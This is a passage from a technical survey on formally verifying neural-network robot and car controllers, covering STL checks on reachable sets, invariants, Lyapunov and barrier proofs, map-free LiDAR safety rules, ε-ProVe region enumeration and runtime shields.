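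### Deciding an STL formula on the sets

Checking that every set stays clear of the walls covers a safety property. The full requirement for the robot in the room was

φ = G₀₋₃₀ (c ≥ 0) ∧ F₀₋₂₀ G₀₋₅ (h ≥ 0)

where c is the margin to the walls and h the margin to the 5° heading limit. On a set of states, a condition such as h ≥ 0 can have three values. It is true if it holds for the whole set, false if it holds nowhere in the set, and otherwise undecided. G is true if its condition is true at every moment in the interval, false if it is false at any moment, and otherwise undecided. F is true if its condition is true at some moment, false if it is false at every moment, and otherwise undecided.

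Suppose the robot stands at the centre of the room, starts with a heading between 80° and 100°, and turns at the rate ω = −0.5 sin θ. If it adjusts its turn rate continuously, then tan(θ/2) = tan(θ₀/2) · e^(−t/2), where θ₀ is the starting heading. The sets are:

| Time | Headings | h ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 80° to 100° | false |
| 5 s | 7.9° to 11.2° | false |
| 6 s | 4.8° to 6.8° | undecided |
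| 7 s | 2.9° to 4.1° | true |
| 12 s | 0.2° to 0.3° | true |

From 7 s to 12 s the whole set stays within 5° of the goal. G₀₋₅ (h ≥ 0) is therefore true at 7 s, which makes F₀₋₂₀ G₀₋₅ (h ≥ 0) true. The robot stays 2 m from the nearest wall, so φ is true for every start in the set.

A result can be "undecided" because the computed sets are too large, because some starts satisfy the formula while others violate it, or because every start satisfies the formula but at different times. For example, a robot that turns left at 18° per second faces the door at some point in the first 20 s, whatever its starting heading. But if that heading is unknown, the set of possible headings is the full circle at every moment, so "facing" is always undecided, and so is F₀₋₂₀ facing. Splitting the starting headings into 45 pieces of 8° solves this, because each piece fits inside the 10° window as it passes.

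The same calculation works with lower and upper bounds on the robustness value in place of the three truth values. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites work on such an interval version and on a version with four truth values.

### Turning the formula into a network

Hashemi and colleagues avoid the problem of different times by combining the closed loop and the formula into a ReLU network that computes the robustness value ρ of an entire run. The network copies each state forward so that all of them are available at the end. It then finds a minimum or maximum by comparing values in pairs over successive rounds, so the minimum of 301 values takes nine rounds. An ordinary network verifier can find the range of ρ over all starting states.

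They used star sets in two ways. The exact version splits a set whenever a ReLU unit could be on or off, while the approximate version keeps one larger set:

| System | Steps | Exact range of ρ | Time | Approximate range of ρ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 100 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 s |
| Three state variables | 50 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 s | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 s |
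| Cruise control | 53 | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s |

For the first two systems, the formula is true but the approximate range includes zero, so the faster method cannot decide it. The faster method is enough for cruise control because the margin is large.

The exact method can also detect small differences between formulas. In one test, a point had to visit four regions in order, reaching the last one 8 to 9 steps after the third. The formula held for every start. With a window of 9 to 10 steps, ρ ranged from −0.33 to 0.10, so the formula failed for some starts.

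This version needs a controller made of ReLU units and a motion model that is either linear or a ReLU network. In most of the tests, Hashemi and colleagues trained a network to approximate the equations of motion, so the proof applies to that network. For a LiDAR robot that turns, one would also have to replace the division by the cosine with a piecewise linear approximation and allow for its error.

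For other networks, they propose checking only the corners of small boxes of starting points. If ρ is at least 0.1 at every corner and changes by at most 2 per metre, it is positive throughout any box with a diagonal below 5 cm. They split any box that fails this test and check again. A small example with tanh units began with four squares, needed two more rounds of splitting, and took 90 s in total. The method needs a tight bound on how fast ρ can change, and for general nonlinear motion their bounds were too large to give an answer.

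### Exact checks over a few steps

Mixed-integer linear programming offers another exact method for piecewise linear loops. It looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions, where some of the numbers must be whole. A ReLU unit y = max(0, z), with z between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, becomes

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·δ,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ),  δ = 0 or 1

If δ = 1, these conditions force y = z, and if δ = 0, they force y = 0. We write one copy of the controller and the motion for each step and add the condition that the run breaks the requirement. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the requirement holds for that number of steps.

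This also works when the surroundings are unpredictable. Suppose a wheel may slip in any step, so the robot drives on without turning. Each state then has two possible successors, and a requirement has to specify whether it applies to every possible future or to at least one. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express both. In a version of CTL with step limits, AG¹⁰ clear means that the robot stays clear of the walls for ten steps in every possible future, and EF¹⁰ facing means that it faces the door within ten steps in at least one.

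Ten steps with two possibilities each give 1,024 futures. A solver can handle them as one large problem, or check them separately in parallel and stop as soon as one breaks the rule. This is useful for finding failures soon after the start, but 300 steps would give 2³⁰⁰ futures, far too many to list.

### Learned reachable sets

Backward sets can also identify the starting states from which the robot could satisfy the formula if it chose its commands well. The standard method solves a partial differential equation on a grid of states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) train a network to approximate the solution in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*.

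A robot may have time to reach either A or B within 20 s, but not both. The DeepSTLReach method therefore computes a backward set for each order of visits and combines these sets.

In one test, a simulated robot had to wait for 5 s at either of two places, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The trained network produced the backward set in 0.038 s, compared with 39.5 s for the standard calculation. Choi and colleagues tried 100 random starts. The robot completed the task from every start inside the set, and their planner found no solution from any start outside it.

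This is good evidence, but the method isn't sound, because nothing bounds the network's errors between the training points. A penalty during training makes the network less likely to classify a hopeless start as feasible, but doesn't rule it out. Even an exact backward set would only show that suitable commands exist, and the robot's trained controller may choose different ones. Such a set can still save work, because a start from which no commands could succeed needs no further analysis.

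## How can a property be proved for runs of any length?

Reachability analysis covers only a fixed number of steps. Even if it shows that the robot stays clear of the walls for 300 steps, the robot may still hit one at step 301, and the same problem remains after any larger number of steps. The analysis can sometimes prove an "eventually" property that has no deadline. For example, F facing holds if every state in one of the computed sets faces the door. But nobody knows in advance how many steps this takes, and "face the door and keep facing it" also contains an "always", which no number of steps can prove.

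Even exact sets may not help. The toy robot from the last section, which drives straight at the door along the centre line with x′ = 0.96x + 0.22, creeps towards x = 5.5 forever, so each new set contains positions that no earlier set did. One line of arithmetic settles the question anyway: if x is at most 5.5, then x′ is at most 0.96 · 5.5 + 0.22 = 5.5. (Below x = 5 the robot moves 2 cm per step, which cannot take it past 5.02.)

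### Invariants and barrier functions

For a robot on the centre line that faces the door, the positions up to x = 5.5 form an invariant, a set that the closed loop cannot leave. A set I proves a safety property for runs of any length if it meets three conditions:

1. I contains every permitted start.
2. For every state s in I, the next state g(s) is also in I.
3. I contains no unsafe state.

The second condition concerns a single step, so errors don't build up over time. But it must hold for every state in I, including states that no run from a permitted start reaches.

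The set of all safe states is often not an invariant. A robot 0.31 m from a wall is still clear of it, but if the controller drives it forward at 0.22 m/s, the robot is only 0.288 m away one step later. The difficulty is finding a smaller set of safe states that the robot cannot leave.

A barrier function B describes such a set by a formula, B(s) ≤ 0. The three conditions become:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every permitted start
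- if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(g(s)) ≤ 0
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state

On the centre line, B = x − 5.5 works. For a system that moves and reacts continuously, the second condition is usually that B must decrease wherever B = 0, so that no run can cross the boundary.

### Lyapunov functions

To prove that the robot eventually reaches a goal, one needs a quantity that keeps decreasing. Suppose V(s) is never negative and falls by at least ε per step until the robot reaches the goal. A robot that starts at s₀ then reaches the goal within V(s₀)/ε steps, rounded up, because V would otherwise become negative. For the drone that flew at least 1 cm per step towards y ≥ 3.5, V is the remaining distance and ε is 1 cm. Without a minimum decrease, V could fall by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, never losing more than 1 in total, and the robot might never reach the goal.

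A Lyapunov function proves both that the robot approaches a resting state s\* and that it stays near it. In some region D around s\*, it has to satisfy:

- V(s\*) = 0, and V(s) > 0 for every other state in D
- V(g(s)) < V(s) for every state in D except s\*

If V and g are continuous, and the set where V ≤ c is closed, bounded and inside D, then every run that starts in this set stays in it and converges to s\*. Tariq and colleagues used functions of this kind to verify the regions for their rotation controllers.

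A trained network rarely meets the second condition right next to the goal, because the robot it controls tends to settle slightly off target. A practical proof therefore requires V to fall only outside a small set around the goal, and shows separately that this set is an invariant.

### Turning to the door and holding

For the robot in the room, V can simply be the size of the heading error. Let e be the error in radians, between −π and π, and let the robot turn on the spot. An ideal controller would command ω = −e, a gain of 1 per second. Suppose a network verifier has proved that the trained network's turn rate is always within 0.05 rad/s of this, for every position in the room that is clear of the walls and every error of up to 150°. Since e′ = e + 0.1 · ω, it follows that

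|e′| ≤ 0.9 · |e| + 0.005

In each step, the error shrinks by a tenth, except for at most 0.005 rad. After k steps,

|eₖ| ≤ 0.05 + 0.9ᵏ · (|e₀| − 0.05)

The bound starts at 150° (2.618 rad) and falls to 5.04° after 40 steps and 4.82° after 41. So the robot is within 5° of the goal after at most 4.1 s.

Once the heading error is within 5° (0.0873 rad), it stays there, because the error after the next step is at most 4.8° (0.0835 rad). The set of headings within 5° is therefore an invariant. The set within 150° is also an invariant, because one step reduces the largest possible error to 135.3°, so the robot never leaves the range for which the verifier checked the network. Within a step, the heading turns steadily from one value to the next, so the limits also hold between samples. This proves FG facing, with a deadline of 4.1 s.

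The result depends on how far the network may deviate from the ideal turn rate:

| Largest deviation (rad/s) | Error the bound settles at | Steps from 150° to within 5° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 33 |
| 0.02 | 1.1° | 35 |
| 0.05 | 2.9° | 41 |
| 0.08 | 4.6° | 56 |
| 0.10 | 5.7° | no proof |

The limit is about 0.087 rad/s, which is 5° in radians. Above it, the proof fails because the robot can settle with an error of more than 5°. For example, a controller that always commands 0.09 rad/s too much to the left satisfies ω = −e + 0.09, so the robot stops turning when the error is 0.09 rad, or 5.2°. Far from the goal, the proof can tolerate much larger deviations as long as the error still shrinks, so a verifier could use a loose bound for large errors and a tight one near the door.

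No continuous controller can meet the bound at every heading, by the circle argument. The turn rate would have to jump by almost 6.2 rad/s where the robot faces directly away from the goal, so the proof excludes headings within 30° of that direction.

The bound on the network still has to be proved. The turn rate depends on the LiDAR scan, so the verifier must cover every position as well as every heading. Cells of 5 cm and 5° give 440,640 cases, each of which needs only a one-step check. But the check has to treat ω + e as a single quantity. If the verifier bounds ω and e separately, even a perfect network fails on cells wider than 2.9°, because ω and e each vary by more than 0.05 within the cell. If the robot also drives while it turns, its position needs a separate invariant.

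### A car that never hits the one ahead

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) divide the work similarly in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They first use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program with continuous motion, to prove a control envelope, a rule stating which commands are allowed in each state. They then check whether a network obeys the rule.

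Their introductory example carries over to a robot that drives straight at a wall. Let p be its distance to the wall minus the 0.3 m margin, and let the next command come within T seconds. The envelope allows any speed v with

p − T · v > 0

If p is positive now, it is still positive when the next command comes, whichever allowed speed the controller picks. So p > 0 is an invariant, and the robot stays clear of the wall forever. For a particular network, we still have to show that its speed satisfies the inequality for every positive p. This check involves only the network, but passing it guarantees that the closed loop is safe.

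In the main study, a car follows another car of the same length L in a single lane. Let x and v be its position and speed, and let b be the weakest braking it can count on. The car ahead has position X and speed V, and may brake as hard as B. A crash is avoidable if the follower would stop in time even when both brake:

x + v²/(2b) + L < X + V²/(2B)

An allowed acceleration must keep this true until the controller's next chance to brake, which may be up to T seconds away. Prebet and colleagues prove that every controller that stays inside this envelope avoids collisions however long it runs, even if reaction time and braking force vary. They prove a matching result for a car that drives ahead of another. KeYmaera X checks each proof in about 15 seconds.

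This theorem covers the envelope, and neither of the two networks they trained stays inside it:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | standard simulator | more emergency braking by other cars |
| Crashes in 1,000 tests with a braking car ahead | 996 | 0 |
| Regions of inputs that break the rule | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them all | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Crashes simulated from these regions, car ahead drives normally | 538 | 4,852 |
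| Crashes simulated from these regions, car ahead brakes | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network passed all 1,000 tests, yet the verifier found thousands of situations in which it crashes. In a few of these, the car crashed even when it braked at once, because the simulator's time steps were too coarse. With finer steps, braking at once prevented the crash, but the network still crashed in almost all of these cases. When Prebet and colleagues added a shield that replaced forbidden commands, the first network's crashes in the braking tests fell from 996 to zero.

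The networks receive exact positions and speeds, and the study does not model LiDAR. For a robot that only drives straight at a wall, a single forward ray would supply p. A robot that turns would need an envelope that also covers its heading.

### Letting software find the invariant

In the examples so far, a person chose the invariant. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) search for one automatically in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. Their controllers are recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. The method accepts any LTL formula, but it sometimes has to return "unknown" because the general problem is undecidable. It combines three techniques.

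The first method unrolls the loop for a fixed number of steps, which can prove "eventually" properties and refute "always" properties. The second, lasso search, can refute "eventually" properties by finding a run that returns to an earlier state, including the hidden state, without having reached the goal. In a deterministic loop, such a run repeats forever, as with the TurtleBots that kept turning left and right.

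The third technique can prove "always" by searching for an invariant in one of two ways. The first search begins with the permitted starting states and adds those reachable in one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. The heading proof needs only one step, because errors of up to 150° shrink to at most 135.3°. The second search begins with all possible states and applies the loop until only safe states remain. Neither search would find the simple invariant x ≤ 5.5 for the toy robot on the centre line. The first would never finish, because each step adds new positions closer to x = 5.5. The second would never rule out x = 5.8, which is inside the forbidden zone, because a robot placed there stays there.

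Hosseini and colleagues tested "always" on a cart that balances a pole. The cart starts at the centre with the pole upright, and the pole must never lean further than a given limit. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the software proved this for limits of 4.5°, 6°, 9° and 18°, in 5 to 12 seconds each. A network with one layer of 16 units violated all four limits. With one layer of 32 units, the software found an invariant for 4.5° in 41 seconds but ran out of time at 6° and 18°, although a pole that stays within 4.5° also stays within those limits. (As printed, the formula limits the lean to one side only, so a pole that falls the other way would satisfy it.)

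The "eventually" property required a pendulum to swing up to near its highest point. The search covered 20 steps. For the network with two layers of 10 units, three of the four checks exceeded the 10,000-second limit.

The lasso search also has a flaw as printed. It reports a failure as soon as the set of states at one step overlaps the set at an earlier step, but two different runs can cause such an overlap. Suppose robots start with errors between 80° and 100° and all turn 5° per step towards the door. After one step their errors lie between 75° and 95°, which overlaps the starting range, so the algorithm would report that some robot never faces the door, even though they all eventually do. The search should instead check whether a single run visits the same state twice. The pendulum starts from a range of positions, so any failures reported for it are reliable only if the software uses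 this stricter test.

In principle, the method can prove "eventually always" properties such as FG facing by unrolling the loop until every run has entered an invariant. However, Hosseini and colleagues tested such nested formulas only with time limits of at most nine steps. Memory also makes invariants harder to find, because each hidden unit adds a dimension. A robot with three physical quantities and 16 hidden units needs an invariant in 19 dimensions.

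The method allows any piecewise linear sensor model, so a turning LiDAR would again need an approximation. None of the experiments includes LiDAR. The experiments replace sines and cosines in the equations of motion with piecewise linear approximations, so the results apply to those approximations.

### Proving a track one segment at a time

An invariant for a whole building is much harder to find than one for a heading. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this problem by dividing a racetrack into segments. They prove that the LiDAR-steered car from the earlier seven-second proofs completes any track built from five types of segment: straights, and 90° and 120° turns to the left and right.

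Each type has an entry region and an exit region. The proof has two parts:

1. From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
2. Every state in an exit region, expressed in the next segment's coordinates, lies in that segment's entry region, whichever type comes next.

By induction, the car never crashes and keeps completing segments forever. This proves both an "always" property and an "eventually" property with no time bound, although each computation covers only one segment. The heading proof has the same structure. Turning reduces the robot's heading error from as much as 150° to at most 5°, and holding keeps it within 5°.

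The entry region is small. The car must be between 75 and 83 cm from the left wall of a 1.5 m wide track and travel at exactly 2.4 m/s, and its heading may vary by only about 0.35° in total. The region extends 24 cm along the track because the controller can detect a new segment up to one step late. The controller must steer the car back into this region after every turn. Ivanov and colleagues retrained it three or four times with different rewards before the proof succeeded.

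One network steers through 90° turns and straights, and another steers through 120° turns. The same networks handle left turns using a mirrored scan. Six other networks identify the type of segment the car is in from the scan. They sometimes misidentify it, for instance when the corner is still out of range, so the proof covers the combined controller, including these errors.

For the computation, Ivanov and colleagues enlarged the entry region slightly and split it into 1,000 pieces, which they checked with Verisig:

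| Segment | Pieces | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 1,000 | 5.8 h |
| 90° left | 1,000 | 7.1 h |
| 120° right | 1,000 | 12.2 h |
| 120° left | 1,000 | 11.4 h |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 0.93 h |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 0.04 h |

Verifying the turns takes about 36,500 core-hours in total, or 19 days on their 80-core machine if every core is always busy. Some pieces of the 120° turns took more than 60 hours each, because there are more walls a ray might hit in the wider corner.

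Straights can be arbitrarily long, but in the middle of a long one, the scan doesn't depend on how far along the car is, so one computation covers every position there. Ivanov and colleagues first looked for an ordinary invariant, but the car may drift slightly out of a typical candidate set before the network steers it back. They instead used a recurrent set, to which the car returns after a fixed number of steps. Between returns, the car stays within a larger safe set and moves forward. The part of the proof that covers the length of straights took only about two and a half minutes.

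The proof models LiDAR explicitly, again with 21 rays and no noise. No other study of unlimited runs discussed here has a proof that covers both an exact LiDAR model and a neural network that takes the scan as input.

### Segments with an unreliable sensor

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) replace the sensor formula with measured error rates. For each true state of the car, they count how often a perception network gives each estimate of that state. They use these frequencies to model the closed loop as a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities.

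The proof for a segment now has a probability attached. Let φ be a condition on how likely the car is to be in each state at the start of a segment. Suppose that whenever φ holds, the car fails in the segment with probability at most ε, and if it does not fail, φ holds again at the end. Then the probability of failing within k segments is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

Watson and colleagues apply this to a simplified version of the racing car on a grid. It moves one square per step, turns in steps of 45° and has 30 steps to complete a segment. Hitting a wall or running out of time counts as failure. For the three sets of segment types they tried, the lowest values of ε that worked, and the bounds that follow from them, are:

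| Segments allowed | ε | Bound for 4 segments | Bound for 10 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight, right | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Straight, right, left | 0.74 | 0.995 | over 0.999 |

Only the first row is useful for runs of any length, because any positive ε pushes the bound towards 1 as the run gets longer. The bounds are also loose. If the car has at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre and facing straight ahead, a direct calculation gives a failure probability of at most 0.069 for four right turns and 0.338 for four left turns. Preparing all three segment types for these calculations took only about six minutes.

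The method can handle large networks because it only samples their outputs. In a second case, an aircraft uses a camera to stay on the centre line of a taxiway, and a 24-layer network estimates its heading from the images. The estimate is correct for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. Starting near the ideal position, the aircraft strays too far with probability 0.03 over two bright stretches and 0.55 over two dark ones.

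The car's perception network reads a simulated 21-ray LiDAR, but the proof uses only the network's sampled error rates, not the rays themselves. The method treats these rates as exact, but the network could still make rare errors on straight segments, where the sampled rate is zero. The method also assumes that the rates depend only on the segment type and the grid state, and that the car always knows which type of segment it is in.

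### Choosing the order of the segments

A robot with a task such as "visit A, then B" can choose which segment comes next, whereas on a racetrack the surroundings determine it. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) assumes that the robot already has several trained networks, each of which steers it towards one place. The algorithm looks for an order in which the networks complete the task from every permitted start.

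The algorithm first translates the LTL formula into an automaton. For "visit A, then B", the automaton has the states "waiting for A", "waiting for B" and "done". To move from the first state to the second, the robot must reach A without entering B. The algorithm computes reachable sets for the network that steers towards A. If they avoid B and one of them lies entirely inside A, the transition is safe, and the set inside A becomes the starting set for the next network. If the check fails, the algorithm goes back and tries another route through the automaton.

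The 2022 version requires known, linear motion. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), requires only a simulator and a limit on the disturbances. Its method simulates many sampled states, draws the smallest convex shape around the results and adds a margin. Each such set may miss some reachable states with probability at most δ, so the theorem guarantees only that a plan of F steps succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ)ᶠ, although the paper aims for probability one. With δ = 0.001 and 300 steps, the guarantee is 74%.

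Both versions give the networks the robot's exact state, so neither models the LiDAR. They also exclude the "always" operator, so every task ends after finitely many steps. To make the robot visit A, then B, and then face the door indefinitely, one could end the plan with a network that has an invariant, such as the one in the heading proof. The last reachable set at B would then have to lie within the starting states that proof allows, where the heading error is at most 150°.

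## What can be proved when the robot has no map?

The proofs so far relied on knowing where the walls are. Without a map, a verifier cannot compute the scan from the robot's position. If it treats the readings as free variables, it cannot prove "never touch a wall" for any robot that ever drives forward. In every room, however, a correct reading gives the length of free space along its ray. One can therefore write the requirement as a rule about scans and commands, such as "if the ray ahead is short and a side is free, do not go forward", and a network verifier can check it for every allowed scan.

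### From a rule about scans to a proof about walls

In simple rooms, a rule of this kind is enough to prove safety for runs of any length. Suppose the robot's LiDAR has 24 rays, 15° apart all the way round, and the robot must stay at least 0.3 m from every wall. The rule is:

if any reading is below 0.325 m, the forward speed must be zero

In a room without furniture or protruding corners, at least one ray points within 7.5° of the direction to the nearest point on a wall. If that point is at distance D, the ray's reading is at most D/cos 7.5° = 1.009 · D. A robot less than 0.322 m from a wall therefore has a reading below 0.325 m and stays where it is. A robot at least 0.322 m from every wall moves at most 2.2 cm in one step, so it remains at least 0.3 m from every wall. By induction, a robot that starts at least 0.3 m from the walls stays at least that far away forever, whatever the size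 of the room.

Under this rule, though, a robot that stops 0.31 m from a wall can turn but never drives again, so a practical rule would have to let it drive away from the wall. The argument also fails for furniture, because neighbouring rays are 13 cm apart at half a metre and a chair leg can stand between them without changing any reading.

The proof that the robot turns to the door and holds its heading also works without a map, as long as the robot turns on the spot. That proof needed the network's turn rate to stay within 0.05 rad/s of an ideal value at every position in the room. Without a map, the turn rate must stay that close for every possible scan, so the LiDAR scan can have almost no effect on the turn rate while the robot turns.

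### Six checks on 780 TurtleBot networks

Amir and colleagues checked their 780 TurtleBot networks, all of which had done well in training, against rules that need no map. Each network has nine inputs: seven LiDAR readings, spaced 30° apart and capped at 1 m, plus the angle and distance to a target. It has two layers of 16 ReLU units and three outputs, one for each command: drive 5 cm forward, turn 30° left, or turn 30° right. The robot carries out the command with the highest output.

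Three of the checks concern collisions. In the "forward" check, the network must not choose to drive forward when the front reading is between 13.5 and 18.5 cm and the other six are at least 20 cm. The LiDAR sits in the middle of the robot, so a reading of 13.5 cm means contact, and a 5 cm step forward from 18.5 cm would cause it. The "left" and "right" checks are the same, except that the short reading comes from a ray pointing 30° to one side.

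The other three checks look for loops in which the robot turns forever without driving. To find them, the verifier has to follow the robot over several steps, but without a map it normally can't compute the next scan from the current one. Amir and colleagues solve this by making the turn angle equal to the spacing of the rays. If the robot reads (l₁, l₂, …, l₇) from left to right and turns right by 30°, each ray now points where its right-hand neighbour did. The next scan is (l₂, l₃, …, l₈), in which only l₈ is new.

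To find a case where the robot turns right and then left, the verifier joins two copies of the network. Some of their readings are in the same direction, which leaves eight free readings instead of 14. To find a case where the robot keeps turning the same way, the verifier needs 12 copies, because 12 turns of 30° make a full circle. Those copies have 84 readings but only 12 different directions, so 12 distances determine all the readings.

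A right–left loop can arise in open space. Suppose all seven rays read 1 m, the target is 0.8 m away and 15° to the right, and the network drives forward only if the target is within 10° of straight ahead. The robot turns right by 30°, which puts the target 15° to its left. It then turns left by 30°, which puts the target 15° to its right again. The inputs are now the same as at the start, so the robot repeats these two turns forever without hitting anything or reaching the target.

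The table shows how many of the 260 networks from each training algorithm failed each check:

| Check | Steps | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, left | 1 | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, forward | 1 | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, right | 1 | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Right–left loop | 2 | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circle to the left | 12 | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full circle to the right | 12 | 56 | 120 | 30 |

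At least one collision check failed for 752 networks, and only two, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. The verifier, Marabou, usually took seconds for a single step, minutes for two steps and hours for 12. About 29% of the 12-step checks ended without a result, nearly all because they reached the 12-hour limit, so the figures in the last two rows may be too low.

Amir and colleagues also searched for collision violations with a gradient attack, which changes the input in small steps to push the network towards the wrong command. The attack found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126. The attack made only one attempt per check, starting from the centre of the allowed inputs. Repeated attempts might have found more violations, but no number of failed attempts would prove that a network obeys a rule.

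### What failing a check means

A violation shows that the network gives the wrong command for some allowed scan, but the robot may never encounter that scan. With seven thin rays, any combination of readings is possible in principle, because one could place a thin post at the right distance along each ray. The rooms where the robot works may never contain such an arrangement, however. In the empty 6 m by 4 m room, for example, all seven rays read 1 m wherever the robot is at least 1 m from every wall.

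A violation does not always lead to a collision either. Suppose a post stands 18.5 cm away and 30° to the left. After one forward step, the post is still 14.4 cm from the robot's centre. The robot would have to step forward again to hit it, and the check does not cover whether the network would choose that step.

Rare violations can still matter. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) selected 25 agents trained in a simple grid world, where each agent senses obstacles in four directions. Each agent had completed 500 test episodes, or about 120,000 moves, without a collision. A verifier found violations in 0.05% to 0.09% of the input space. When the agents started near these inputs, their collision rates were 1.1% to 2.1%. The rules for this grid world cover every possible collision, but the rules the study used for a LiDAR robot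 with 15 rays do not.

### What passing a check means

The two networks that passed all six checks are not proved safe. A real robot carries out whichever command its network scores highest, even if the lead is small, but the checks counted a violation only if the wrong command led by a certain margin. Amir and colleagues required this margin to compare the three training algorithms fairly. For the collision checks, they chose a margin larger than the lead in 75% of ordinary decisions.

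The collision checks also miss most head-on approaches to a flat wall. At 14 cm from the wall, the front ray reads 14 cm and the two rays beside it read 16.2 cm. The "forward" check doesn't apply there, because it covers only scans in which those two rays read at least 20 cm. When the robot faces the wall squarely, the check applies only between 17.3 and 18.5 cm. A robot that drives forward from 19 cm skips this band, reaches 14 cm and can then hit the wall without breaking any of the three rules.

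The three loop checks cover every loop in which the robot turns on the spot. While the robot only turns, its position stays the same and it has 12 possible headings, each of which always produces the same command. If it reverses direction, it returns to a heading where it has already chosen to turn, and a right–left loop begins. Otherwise, it goes round the full circle. Apart from the margin, a robot that passes the checks and has at least 20 cm of free space in every direction must therefore drive forward by its 12th command.

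This still doesn't prove that the robot reaches the target. A robot that alternates between driving forward and turning left follows a 12-sided path about 19 cm across and returns to its start after 24 commands. It never loops on the spot, so it passes all three checks, but it can go round this path forever. Excluding such paths would require knowing how the readings change when the robot moves forward, and the overlapping scans don't show this.

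A robot can be safe but too cautious to complete its task. One of the two successful networks will drive forward when an obstacle is slightly more than 0.42 m ahead. The other never drives forward when an obstacle is closer than 0.88 m, so it may not approach a target in front of a wall.

### Finding the inputs where a network is safe

Nearly every network breaks some rule somewhere, so it is useful to know where. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, developed a method called ε-ProVe that divides the inputs into boxes, each with a range for every input:

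1. Draw n random inputs from the box and run the network on them.
2. If all of them obey the rule, mark the box as safe. If all of them break it, mark the box as unsafe.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in half along one input and repeat with both halves, down to a minimum size.

Suppose the toy controller from the first example must not exceed 0.12 m/s when the front reading is between 0.5 m and 1 m. Its speed there is 0.4 · front − 0.2, so it obeys the rule up to 0.8 m. The full range gives mixed results, so the method cuts it in half. It marks 0.5–0.75 m as safe, but 0.75–1 m is still mixed, so it cuts that half again. It then marks 0.875–1 m as unsafe and continues with 0.75–0.875 m.

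ε-ProVe is fast because it only has to run the network. For a navigation network with 22 inputs and two layers of 64 units, it found 545 safe boxes in about a minute. The boxes covered 64.7% of the input space, compared with a safe share of 67.6% estimated from a million random samples. For a small network with two inputs, an exact count took almost four hours and found that 79.1% of the input space was safe, while ε-ProVe found 78.5% in 0.4 seconds.

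A box marked as safe may still contain violations, because the method has tested only n of its points. If a share q of the box breaks the rule, the probability that all n samples miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.5% and n = 3,500, this is about one in 42 million. The method therefore guarantees, with high confidence, that at most 0.5% of each box marked as safe breaks the rule.

### Shields for the remaining inputs

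A shield checks each command while the robot is running and replaces it if it would break a rule. Because checking every command takes time, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switch the shield on only where the network might fail. They use ε-ProVe to find boxes of inputs that look safe, then check each box with Marabou, which turns the statistical guarantee into a proof. They merge the remaining boxes, about 60,000 in one task, into a smaller number of larger ones. At each step, the robot checks whether its current input lies in one of these larger boxes and uses the shield only if it does. Merging can add safe inputs to the shielded region, which adds computing time but doesn't make the robot less safe.

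For five LiDAR robots without a map, a permanent shield made each run take 4.4 to 4.8 times as long to compute. With the selective shield, runs took 1.5 to 3.6 times as long. The selective shield was active in 1.3% to 3.4% of steps for three of the networks, but in more than half for the other two. To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step for these robots, so the safe boxes have only the statistical guarantee. They also note that an obstacle between two rays can go undetected, so the robot may obey every rule and still collide.

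A shield also needs a permitted command for every situation. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check this before the robot starts. A solver searches for a combination of scan and past commands that leaves no permitted command. If no such combination exists, the rules are realizable. Tests alone can miss such combinations. One version of their shield always found a permitted command in 500 test runs, but the solver showed that in some situations it would have none.

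Their results also show what happens to a robot that a shield keeps from colliding. One of their simulated robots ignored its LiDAR and collided in 78% of runs:

| Shield | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 78% |
| Collision rules | 40% | 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 47% | 1% |
| Both, choosing the turn closest to the network's | 69% | 1% |

With the collision rules alone, 60% of runs ended with neither a collision nor an arrival. Many robots moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. Under the loop rules, a robot may not repeat a recent command in nearly the same position. These rules helped, but they do not guarantee arrival, because a robot can wander without repeating its recent moves. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the LiDAR did not detect.

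### A small network after a large model

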